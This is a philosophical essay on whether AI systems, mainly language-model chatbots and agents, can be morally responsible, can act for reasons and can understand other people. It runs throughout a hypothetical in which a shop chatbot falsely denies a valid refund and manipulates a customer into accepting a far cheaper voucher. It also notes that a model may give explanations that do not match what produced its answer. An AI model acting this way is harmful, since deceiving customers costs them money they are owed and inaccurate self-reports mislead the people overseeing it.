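# Whether AI systems can be morally responsible and understand other people

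## What do moral responsibility and social understanding mean?

Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for something one has done. Social understanding is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to use that in dealing with them. Philosophers and psychologists developed both ideas with humans in mind, using small children and occasionally chimpanzees as test cases. People now also ask whether AI systems can deserve blame when they do harm, and whether they understand the people they talk to. These questions mainly concern language models, the programs behind current chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next.

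Suppose a woman buys a coffee machine for £180 and it breaks after three weeks. The shop's published policy gives customers thirty days to claim a refund on faulty goods, so the shop owes her £180. When she contacts the chatbot on the shop's website, it replies that refunds cover only unopened goods, adds that many customers in her position prefer a £20 voucher, and offers her one. She accepts the voucher, which is worth £160 less than the shop owed her.

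### Four meanings of "responsible"

The chatbot is causally responsible because its message is part of what cost her the money, just as a worn brake can be responsible for a crash. Role responsibility comes with a position. Somebody at the shop has the job of keeping the chatbot's answers in line with the refund policy, even on days when nothing goes wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such duties prospective responsibility. Legal responsibility depends on whom the law would make pay, and under strict liability that can be a company in which nobody meant any harm. Moral responsibility is being a fitting target of blame or praise for an action, rather than merely having caused it.

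None of these implies the others. A young child can cause an accident without being the kind of agent who can be blamed. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect.

Being responsible is also different from being blamed. If the customer later reads the policy and sends the chatbot an angry message, she is holding it responsible. Whether it is responsible depends on what capacities it has and whether its reply came from them in the right way. The same distinction applies to praise, but praise has a higher threshold. Small wrongs can earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour, such as telling the customer how to get her money back, seems too little to earn praise. Philosophers write far more about blame, partly because it often exposes its target to sanctions.

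A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold to moral demands. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The customer is both. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, because people owe it care but can't hold it to moral demands. Most people would assume that the chatbot is neither, but each assumption needs its own argument, because a system that could suffer might still be unable to grasp a moral reason.

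### Control and knowledge

According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually name two conditions for a person to deserve blame for an action, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had the kind of control over the action that responsibility needs. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and why it mattered morally. Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, as the entry's notes record, but most treat the two conditions as separate.

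On one standard view, control means that the agent could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged that idea in 1969 with an example that can be adapted to the clerk. Suppose a supervisor wants the clerk to refuse the refund and can interfere with his thinking if he wavers. The clerk refuses for his own reasons, without wavering, so the supervisor does nothing. The clerk could not have done otherwise, yet he seems no less to blame. Critics ask how the supervisor could be certain that the clerk would not waver. If prior causes determine the clerk's choice, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is to blame. If nothing determines it, he may have had an alternative after all.

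Fischer and Ravizza, whose 1998 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the most influential on this approach, side with Frankfurt. For them, responsibility depends on whether the process that produced the action is reasons-responsive, meaning able to recognise reasons and to produce a different action when the reasons differ. A clerk under hypnosis lacks this capacity, because he would refuse the refund whatever the customer told him. Fischer and Ravizza require moderate reasons-responsiveness. A responsible clerk may miss some good reasons, but his responses must form an intelligible pattern. If he would give a refund for a cracked lid, he should also give one for a machine that gives electric shocks. Some of the reasons in the pattern must be moral.

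Under the knowledge condition, the clerk might have to be aware of four things: what he is doing (turning down a valid claim, as opposed to reading out a rule), what is morally significant about it, what will follow from it, and that he could do something else instead. Philosophers disagree about nearly all of this. Some require him to think that his action is wrong, while others require only that he notice what makes it wrong, here that a false statement is costing someone £160. Levy requires him to believe that he has alternatives, and Sartorio argues against this requirement. Many also think that requiring knowledge is too strong. Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man has too little evidence to know that it is arsenic, but he is as blameworthy as if he had known.

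Suppose the clerk was working from last year's policy sheet and believed what he typed. That excuses him unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he deleted the email announcing the new rules. Holly Smith calls this kind of lapse a "benighting act". Zimmerman argues that deleting the email is blameworthy only if the clerk was aware at the time that he was doing wrong. If he wasn't, that ignorance must result from an earlier culpable lapse, which must meet the same condition, and so on. Zimmerman concludes that much everyday blame is unjustified. Opponents reply that awareness need not be so vivid, since a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy. The same argument applies to whoever left last year's sheet in the chatbot's files. When someone seems to deserve blame but no human meets the conditions for it, philosophers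 call this a responsibility gap.

### What blame responds to

Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, starts from what people feel when others help or injure them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt causes a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings reactive attitudes. They respond to the good or ill will that people show one another, and they rest on a demand for some basic regard. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, adds that they also respond to the will people show themselves, which brings in guilt.

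Two kinds of plea can remove the resentment, and Gary Watson later named them *excuses* and *exemptions*. The clerk with the old policy sheet has an excuse because he didn't know and meant the customer no harm, but she can still demand regard from him. "He's only a child" is an exemption, which means that the demand doesn't apply to the agent at all. People then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, treating the agent as something to manage, cure or train. "It's only a chatbot" has the form of an exemption, since people who say it don't mean that the chatbot made an honest mistake.

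Strawson's approach leaves open whether chatbots would become responsible if enough customers sincerely resented them. Watson reads Strawson as saying that no fact about responsibility underlies the practice of holding people responsible. Fischer and Ravizza objected that this would leave no way to criticize a community's practices. Wallace still ties responsibility to the practice but judges the practice by whether it is fair. Others, including Rosen, judge resentment by its content. Rosen holds that resentment includes the thought that the offender showed an objectionable pattern of concern, so resenting a chatbot would be fitting only if the chatbot had concerns of some kind.

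Strawson also wrote as though good and ill will were a single thing. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory needs three conceptions of responsibility, which he developed in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Talbert's 2016 review of the book describes them as follows.

- *Attributability* concerns character. The action reflects what the agent cares about or is committed to, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain.
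- *Answerability* concerns judgment. The agent could have weighed the reasons on the other side, so it makes sense to ask why she did this instead of that, and to approve or disapprove of the answer.
- *Accountability* concerns regard for others, and anger and gratitude belong to it. It takes empathy, which for Shoemaker means coming to see other people's concerns as reasons or coming to feel what they feel.

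Shoemaker's evidence is that some people are responsible in one sense but not in another. A psychopath may merit disdain for his cruelty even though he has great trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be a poor judge of reasons and still be quite able to feel what she has done. Scanlon and other "attributionists" reject the division, holding that an action only has to reflect the agent's own judgments for her to be accountable for it. The division is still useful in the coffee machine case because it replaces one vague question with three: whether the false reply reflected anything the system stably cares about, whether the system could have weighed the customer's claim as a reason to answer differently, and whether it could understand what the loss meant to her.

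### Theory of mind

Understanding what a loss means to someone requires knowing something about her mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" for this ability. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assuming them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They tested a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, who watched thirty-second videos of a human actor failing to reach some bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. The trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not reveal the answer. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on the problem in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box.

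Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah, a chimpanzee, saw the actor as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them, but they conceded that this experiment could not show it. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had often reached for things herself. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do, which requires understanding his purpose but not what he knows. They proposed changing the actor to see whether her choices changed. The worry about familiar sequences is worse for a language model, because its training text contains many stories like the ones that testers use.

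A sharper test uses a false belief. In the best-known version, from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child is asked where she will look for it. A child who considers only where the marble really is will say the box. To say the basket, Leslie (2000) explains, the child has to combine Sally's desire for the marble with her belief about where it is, which is false because Anne moved it. Children can do this by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994).

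Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave the task to autistic children because they suspected that these children had a specific difficulty with other people's beliefs, and the autistic children tended to fail it. But a child can fail for other reasons, such as finding the story hard to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990, in which Sally takes a Polaroid photograph before the object moves and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. A child who passes the photograph task but fails the original one has trouble with beliefs in particular.

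The refund chat has much the same structure. The customer has a valid claim but believes she has none, and anyone predicting that she will close the window has to go by her belief. The chatbot is in the child's position but also in Anne's, because its message caused the false belief.

Social understanding includes judging what people believe and also sharing or caring about what they feel. A swindler can be excellent at judging beliefs without caring about his victims' feelings. Research on autism shows the reverse, that people can have trouble judging beliefs and still empathise. Psychology in Action's *What can the Sally-Anne task really tell you?* points out that, contrary to the stereotype, many autistic people empathise with family, friends and even strangers. This counts against Shoemaker's suggestion that some autistic people are answerable but not accountable because they lack empathy,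 though his category does not depend on that example. Using either capacity in conversation is a further skill. A clerk may see that the customer has misread the rule and feel sorry for her, but still explain it so badly that she leaves without her money. The chatbot's line about other customers preferring the voucher did persuade her, but that alone does not show whether the system represented her beliefs or had merely picked up a phrase that tends to follow complaints.

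### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. Engineers train it on a large body of writing, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes of machine learning in general that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used. Engineers then train the model further on example conversations and reward replies that human raters or automatic checks prefer, so that it answers questions and follows instructions rather than only continuing text. When the customer types her complaint, software passes it to the model together with the conversation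 so far and the shop's instructions. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same complaint may get a different answer another time. A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. Some of its output then triggers actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and the software adds the results to the model's text so that it can work towards a goal over many steps. A chatbot that can only talk is barely an agent in this sense, but one with access to the payment system could have paid the refund itself.

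People who ask whether an AI system can be morally responsible also ask whether it understands others, because people usually direct blame at someone who can understand it.

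## Do AI systems act for reasons and control what they do?

The chatbot meets the control condition only if it controlled its reply in the way that responsibility requires. Philosophers who think some AI systems can do this usually judge a system more by how it behaves when people interact with it than by what it is made of.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency without referring to minds. For them, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the choice of which of its features to observe. At the chosen level, an agent is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Morality is a threshold on what the observer measures. An agent is good if all its actions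 respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If the shop's threshold is that no customer gets less than the policy gives her, one £160 shortfall makes the chatbot evil, though Floridi and Sanders clearly mean less by "evil" than most people do.

On the standard conception, as Brey (2014) sets it out, a moral agent is by definition responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders also drop this requirement. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of something good or bad, and responsible only if it also had the right mental states. (Shoemaker uses "accountability" differently, for something that requires regard for others.) Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility so that people can evaluate an artificial agent without first settling whether it has a mind. If only a being with intentions could be the source of a wrong, an investigator who found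 no guilty human would have nothing to criticize. The distinction lets her identify the program as the source and have someone repair, disconnect or delete it.

The verdict, however, depends on the level at which the system is observed. An observer who looks only at the messages will find the refund chatbot adaptable, because what the customer typed earlier changes how it answers her later, but one who looks at the numbers inside the model will see that none of them change during the chat. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, apply the same three criteria and conclude that current AI systems are not genuine agents. They contrast AI systems, which pursue objectives that somebody else specified, with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts itself to stay alive. Their standard requires more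 than a change of state, so their disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is partly about what "agent" means. Either way, Floridi and Sanders do not give, or claim to give, a reason to resent the chatbot.

### Free will as the best explanation

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps free will but asks less of it than sceptics do. A judge treats a planned crime differently from harm that someone did while sleepwalking, and she doesn't need to think that the criminal could have broken the laws of nature. According to List, she is looking for three ordinary capacities:

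- *Intentional agency*: the agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: the agent sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system has these capacities by using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining and predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For Dennett, anything that people can usefully predict in this way is an intentional system. List also allows a more cautious reading, in which the success of such explanations is evidence that the system really has the capacities, much as successful explanations in physics are evidence for gravity.

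List argues that a computer running a fixed program can still have alternatives, because whether it does depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step. But many different circuit states count as the same state when the system is described by its beliefs and goals, and some of them lead to a refund while others lead to a voucher, so both outcomes are possible given the coarser description. List thinks human choices work the same way, whatever the neurons are doing. He therefore disagrees with those who, following Frankfurt, drop alternatives from the definition. He thinks that when Martin Luther said he could "do no other", Luther meant that he couldn't do otherwise without giving up his values, which still left him a choice.

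An intention causally controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. To meet this test, the chatbot would need an internal state that amounts to treating the customer's claim as invalid. Removing that state should produce the refund, and keeping it while rewording her complaint should still produce the voucher. Researchers can investigate whether a chatbot has a state that works this way. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found that Llama 2 models contained representations of places and dates that stayed consistent when the prompt changed. That is some evidence that language models can have belief-like states, but it doesn't show that such a state about a customer's claim steers what a chatbot offers her.

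List doesn't think everything with a goal has free will. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20°C, but the mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good, and he says the same about a chess computer. A system that acts only when prompted can still have free will while it is active, just as a hibernating animal is an agent when it wakes. In List's view, moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will.

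In 2025 the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two agents, in a paper whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* One is Spitenik, an assassin drone that Martela made up. The other is Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the video game Minecraft using the language model GPT-4. Voyager combines the model with a memory and a way of carrying out plans. It sets itself a task, breaks it into steps, writes code to perform them and revises the code when the game reports a failure. Someone explaining why Voyager made a stone pickaxe would naturally say that it wanted iron, that it could have done something else, and that it made the pickaxe because of its plan. Martela argues that this is the only viable way to explain such behaviour, and concludes that both agents have "functional" free will. He doesn't conclude that they are conscious, or that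 their intentions alter physical chains of causes.

Spitenik is an invented drone, so it shows what the argument would mean in a case of life and death but isn't evidence about any real drone. For Voyager, "only viable" seems too strong, because its makers instructed it to discover as many different things as possible, and that instruction plus the state of the game explains much of what it does. A more general worry is that if a system has free will because nobody has a workable explanation of it in other terms, better tools for reading neural networks could take its free will away without changing the system. List's best reply is that a complete record of a machine's operations would still leave out a real pattern, just as a complete map of someone's neurons would leave out why she turns up to work. This reply works only where explanations by belief and goal keep predicting correctly in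 new situations, which people have to check for each system.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that today's language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. He includes models that also process images or speech, and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In outline:

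1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, so that its actions express something it stands behind and can answer for.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that ability, so they lack free will.
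5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the link between responsibility and commitment by comparing a man who deceives someone with a man who injures someone during an epileptic seizure. Both cause harm, but only the deceiver's act expresses a course of action he has committed himself to.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being *about* something. When a woman sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog and means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness *intrinsic* and the thermometer's *derived*. A promise needs the intrinsic kind because the person making it has to understand what she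 has committed to and be able to recognize later if she has broken it.

Keshet likens a language model to the thermometer because training rewards the model for predicting text, not for truth or understanding. He also draws on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding them, and Stevan Harnad's that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet thinks these arguments also apply to models that take in pictures and sound, because they still rely heavily on text and sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture.

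The paper's title refers to the random draw that picks each token. Because of this draw, the same complaint may get a refund on Monday and a voucher on Tuesday, which can look like a change of mind. Keshet argues that the draw makes the result less predictable without making anyone its author. He thinks reasoning models add nothing relevant. A program may generate five explanations and keep the most common one, but that doesn't mean it recognizes that explanation as better supported.

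### Does having a mechanism rule out reasons?

Keshet is right about sampling, but it matters very little. His conclusion would be the same if the shop set the software to take the most probable token every time. The random draw also comes at the end, after the model has processed everything the customer wrote. Suppose that a chatbot offers a refund in 98% of runs when the machine is faulty and in 3% when the customer simply no longer wants it. The fault explains nearly all of that difference. The draw explains why a customer with a faulty machine sometimes gets the wrong answer, much as a clerk's lapse of attention might.

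Keshet's claim that learned probabilities fully characterize what these models do has a similar problem. A full account of the clerk's neurons wouldn't include the refund policy either, but we wouldn't conclude that he refused for no reason. List makes this point with a passage from Dennett, who describes a person as an assembly of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he has to show that the mechanism in these models lacks it. His remaining arguments for that are about training and grounding.

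Training is weaker support than it looks, because a system can acquire more than its training rewards. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List cites, argue that belief-like states might develop simply because they help a model predict text. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is wrong for reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred replies, because the model must first generate those replies by sampling. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, mentions one such method, which increases the reward while keeping the model close to a reference version. A reward doesn't make anything meaningful to the model, but it does mean that imitating text no longer fully explains what the model produces.

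One objection Keshet answers in an appendix comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so anything with the right organization has the state, whether it is made of cells or silicon. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system itself. But functionalists also require the right organization between input and output, so his reply addresses a cruder theory than theirs. That leaves his claim that intrinsic meaning is something more than organization, which functionalists deny. Neither side can settle this disagreement by pointing to how transformers work.

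Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as it had the right sort of causes, usually ones that respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this but argues that language models fail even the compatibilist's test, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they never recognize a reason as a reason. But a statistical process can still produce a different action whenever the reasons differ, and one can test whether a given chatbot does so.

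### Agents with goals and memory

Keshet makes a better case about ownership, at least for a chatbot that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. He observes that in one chat a model may generate the claim that people should keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. He describes each output as the product of a computation without self-reference.

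His paper doesn't discuss agents that keep goals and records from one task to the next. Suppose the shop gives its chatbot a memory, access to payments and the standing goal of settling claims correctly. On Thursday it reads its record of Monday's chat, compares it with the policy and finds that it misinformed the customer. It sends her the £160 and adds a note to check the policy first. That agent can detect a conflict between two of its outputs, reject one and act on the other. It also gets feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, since a payment either goes through or fails. In these respects it is less like the thermometer than Keshet's description suggests.

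So persistent goals and memory weaken the claim that such systems cannot treat an action as their own, if owning an action means keeping track of it, answering for it and correcting it. They weaken the claim about intrinsic meaning much less. Keshet could say that the agent's memory is more text, which the model processes like any other, and that "I misinformed her" is about the agent only for the people who read it.

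Two further problems concern what the agent would be owning. First, Brophy warns that the explanation a language model gives for an answer may not reflect the process that produced it. If the agent blames an outdated policy sheet in its note, but the reply actually resulted from the shop's preference for vouchers, it has taken responsibility for something that didn't happen. The second problem is where the agent's goals came from. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' "values" through training and the systems cannot critically revise them. The clerk didn't choose his upbringing or the shop's policy either, but he can decide that the policy is a swindle and refuse to apply it. An agent that could correct its conduct only by the shop's standards, and never question them, would own its actions in a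 rather weak sense.

### Varying the reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is useful here because it divides control into parts that can be examined separately. They call recognizing reasons *receptivity* and acting on them *reactivity*. The intelligible pattern they require applies to receptivity. For reactivity, they require only that the same mechanism would, in at least one possible situation, respond to a sufficient reason to do otherwise by doing otherwise. This standard is low because weak-willed people are still to blame for what they do. A clerk who knows he should pay a refund, but refuses in order to hit his sales target, isn't excused by the fact that he nearly always gives in to sales targets. The theory also requires *ownership*, which means that the mechanism must be the agent's own.

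A tester could examine the refund chatbot by changing one detail of the customer's story at a time. Because the chatbot's replies vary randomly, she would have to run each version many times and compare how often each reply comes up.

| What the tester changes | What a system that follows the reasons does |
|---|---|
| The machine works, but the customer dislikes the colour | Stops offering the faulty-goods refund |
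| It broke after three months instead of three weeks | Explains that the thirty days have passed |
| It gives electric shocks instead of leaking | Offers the refund and warns her to unplug it |
| She is rude and spells badly | Gives the same answer as before |
| She says that she needs the money for rent | Takes more care that she knows about the refund |

If the chatbot offers the voucher in every version, it either isn't recognizing the reasons or isn't acting on them. The tester can find out which by asking it, in a fresh chat, whether a customer with this receipt has a valid claim. If it answers correctly but still offers the voucher when a customer complains, it resembles the weak-willed clerk. It would then count as reactive if it paid the customer because of her reasons in even one version. If it can't pick out valid claims at all, it lacks receptivity. A good result still wouldn't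 show whether the chatbot had responded to the moral reason or to words that usually go with it. Settling that requires specially designed tests of moral reasoning.

Fischer and Ravizza ask how *the same mechanism* would behave if the reasons were different, so the answer depends on what counts as part of the mechanism. Suppose the shop's hidden instructions tell the chatbot never to mention refunds. If those instructions are part of the mechanism, the chatbot may refuse whatever the customer writes, like the clerk under hypnosis. If they are another input, the mechanism is the model alone, which might well pay her under other instructions, and the chatbot looks more like a clerk who obeyed a bad order. The theory has no general rule for deciding what belongs to the mechanism, so two people can run identical tests and reach different conclusions about the chatbot's control.

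Ownership is harder still for the chatbot to meet. Fischer and Ravizza added this condition to deal with manipulation. If a neuroscientist secretly installed a new decision-making mechanism in someone's brain, it might respond perfectly to reasons and still not be that person's own. They argue that people must take responsibility for a mechanism to make it their own, which means seeing themselves as the source of what they do, accepting that others may fairly blame them for it, and believing both on suitable evidence. Children come to this gradually as their parents hold them to account. A chatbot can produce "That was my mistake" because its training made the phrase likely after a complaint, so the phrase is poor evidence that it has any view of itself. The requirement also has an odd result for humans, since a man who had sincerely convinced himself that nobody could fairly blame him would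 escape responsibility.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gives a more favourable account of language models, based on reasons-responsiveness and value alignment. The tests in the table could support the claim that these models respond to reasons, but they wouldn't establish ownership, which would require knowing how the chatbot represents itself.

### A definition that a computer could apply

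Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets this dispute aside by assuming that the control condition holds. For current AI systems, he considers an action to be under the system's control if it results from the program running correctly. The refund chatbot meets this condition, and so does the chess computer that List says lacks free will. Beckers adds an exact statement of the causal condition and of the epistemic condition, his version of the knowledge condition.

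Beckers states both in terms of a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations specifying how each depends on the others. One variable stands for the agent's action and another for the outcome. Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of actual facts that together guarantee the outcome. If two snipers' bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment, this definition counts both shots as causes of his death, because each guaranteed it even though neither made a difference to it. Beckers also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it. Otherwise a sniper who held his fire could count as causing a death because he left the way clear for the other sniper's bullet.

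The epistemic condition uses the agent's own probabilities just before it acts. Given that action *a* caused outcome *o*, the agent is responsible for *o* if there was an alternative action *b* for which one of these holds:

- Pr(*o* if *a*) > Pr(*o* if *b*)
- Pr(*o* if *a*) = Pr(*o* if *b*), and *a* was more likely than *b* to *cause* *o*

Take the refund chat. The outcome is that the customer goes without money that the shop owes her, *a* is stating the false rule, and *b* is stating the true one. Suppose that the system gives a probability of 0.7 that she will believe whatever it tells her, 0.1 that she will give up whatever it tells her, and 0.2 that she will look up the policy and claim her refund. Then:

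- Pr(loss if false rule) = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8
- Pr(loss if true rule) = 0.1

In fact she believed the message. The causal condition holds because the false rule and her trust in it together guaranteed the loss, her trust alone did not, and the true rule would not have caused it. The epistemic condition holds because 0.8 is greater than 0.1. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.7, plus a weight α times how much likelier the action was than the alternative to cause the outcome. The false rule had a 0.7 chance of causing the loss and the true rule had none, so the degree is 0.7 + 0.7α.

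The clause about equal probabilities covers cases like a firing squad in which each of ten marksmen is certain that the others will fire. Each believes the probability of death is 1 whether or not he shoots, so without the clause none of them would be responsible. Beckers ranks the chance of causing harm below the chance that the harm occurs because of cases like the following. A man thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his accomplice will set off a bomb. If he turns on his own switch, the explosion is certain, but there is only a 0.4 chance that turning it on will *cause* the explosion. Leaving it off has a 0.6 chance of causing it, since that would connect an extra detonator if the accomplice acts. A rule that only minimized the chance of causing harm would favour turning the switch on, even though this makes the explosion certain.

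Since the definition uses the agent's actual probabilities, it leaves out the part of the knowledge condition that covers what the agent should have known. Suppose the chatbot was working from last year's sheet and gave a probability of zero that its reply would cost the customer anything she was owed. Under the definition, it isn't responsible, however careless it was about checking.

It is also unclear where in a language model to find probabilities of outcomes. The model gives probabilities to tokens, and an 80% chance that the next word is "voucher" is different from an 80% chance that a customer loses her money. Engineers would have to find the second kind of estimate inside the model, prompt the model for it, or attach a program that computes it. Attaching a program would suit Beckers, who wants AI systems to be able to use the definition when they make decisions. The shop could run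 the program before each reply and block any message that made the customer's loss more likely. Its engineers would have to specify in the program that her loss is a bad outcome, because the definition covers both good and bad outcomes. Beckers treats responsibility in this sense as coming before blame and praise, and leaves those for later work.

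## Does moral responsibility require consciousness?

Suppose the refund chatbot responds to a customer's reasons exactly as a good clerk would. If the usual view of current AI systems is right, the clerk still feels things and the chatbot doesn't. Philosophers call this capacity to feel phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the clerk. Sentience, as most of them use the word, is the narrower capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A system has access consciousness if the information in one part of it is available for reasoning and memory. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency. The dispute is about whether a moral agent also has to feel anything.

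### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Philosophers invented zombies to argue that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Her moral zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends much as people do, and feels neither joy nor guilt about any of it. She has no trouble imagining that it does good and harm, since hurricanes do harm too. But she denies that it is a moral agent, and she thinks AI systems are in the same position, although they resemble people in only some of what they do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

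1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one has to know from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that has never felt anything therefore can't understand harm, and it can't value anything either. At most, its "values" are items on a list, each with a number for how much it weighs.
3. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
4. Moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons, so a being without feelings is not a moral agent.

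If a woman asks the zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. But because it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason the woman gave. She requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

In this argument, feeling teaches people what harm is and moves them to do something about it. On the second point, Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Bernáth (2021) adds, in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, that people also use their experiences to revise the moral rules they grew up with. He argues that a care robot without feelings could follow the rules of good care but would not know why they were good.

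Part of Véliz's case is out of date. She writes that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Her examples include chess programs, spam filters and software that targets poor people with advertisements for nearly worthless degrees. But a customer who tells a current chatbot that her machine gives electric shocks may well change its answer, and what she told it looks very much like a reason. This does not undermine Véliz's main argument, because she does not count moral zombies as morally responsible even though they appear to respond to reasons as well as anyone does.

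The argument is also more convincing about a trodden foot than about a refund. To see why the customer should get her £160, one has to understand what the shop promised and that a false statement is about to cost her the money. It isn't obvious that understanding these things requires any experience of pain. Véliz could reply that promises and debts matter only because of how they affect people's lives, and that those effects are ultimately a matter of how people feel. Her argument would then depend on a contested theory of what is valuable.

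### Blaming something that cannot feel

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong, and he thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness. He argues separately that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. A system might understand harm perfectly and still be unable to feel such things.

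Robert Sparrow made a similar point about autonomous weapons in 2007, in a passage that Bernáth quotes. He argued that holding someone responsible means regarding them as a fitting target of punishment or reward, so one must at least be able to imagine punishing them. He found it hard to imagine how anyone would punish a machine. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it.

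Whether it makes sense to punish the chatbot depends on what the punishment is for. The shop could take it offline to protect other customers. Engineers could train it further, giving the false answer a lower reward so that the chatbot is less likely to repeat it. Jaap Hage, a legal theorist whom Bernáth discusses, imagines a program whose decisions take into account that people may hold it responsible. So people could restrain, correct and perhaps deter a system that feels nothing, but they could not take retribution on it, because retribution requires making it suffer for what it did.

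Bernáth thinks blame has the same problem, because he regards it as a mild punishment meant to make the wrongdoer feel guilt or shame. He imagines someone who agrees that you are right to be angry with her and promises to act better in future, but feels nothing. He says you would wonder whether there was any point in blaming her, when you could simply have told her why her action was unacceptable.

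The example shows that one kind of blame would be wasted on this woman, but not that she isn't responsible. She may have known exactly what she was doing, and she still owes the person she hurt an explanation, an apology and perhaps some money. Bernáth sees drawbacks in denying that blame aims at painful feelings. But one can accept that it usually does and still think that a person who can't have those feelings has done something blameworthy.

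### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness and asks whether the team could still build a moral agent. She names four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that a being could have each of them without feeling anything.

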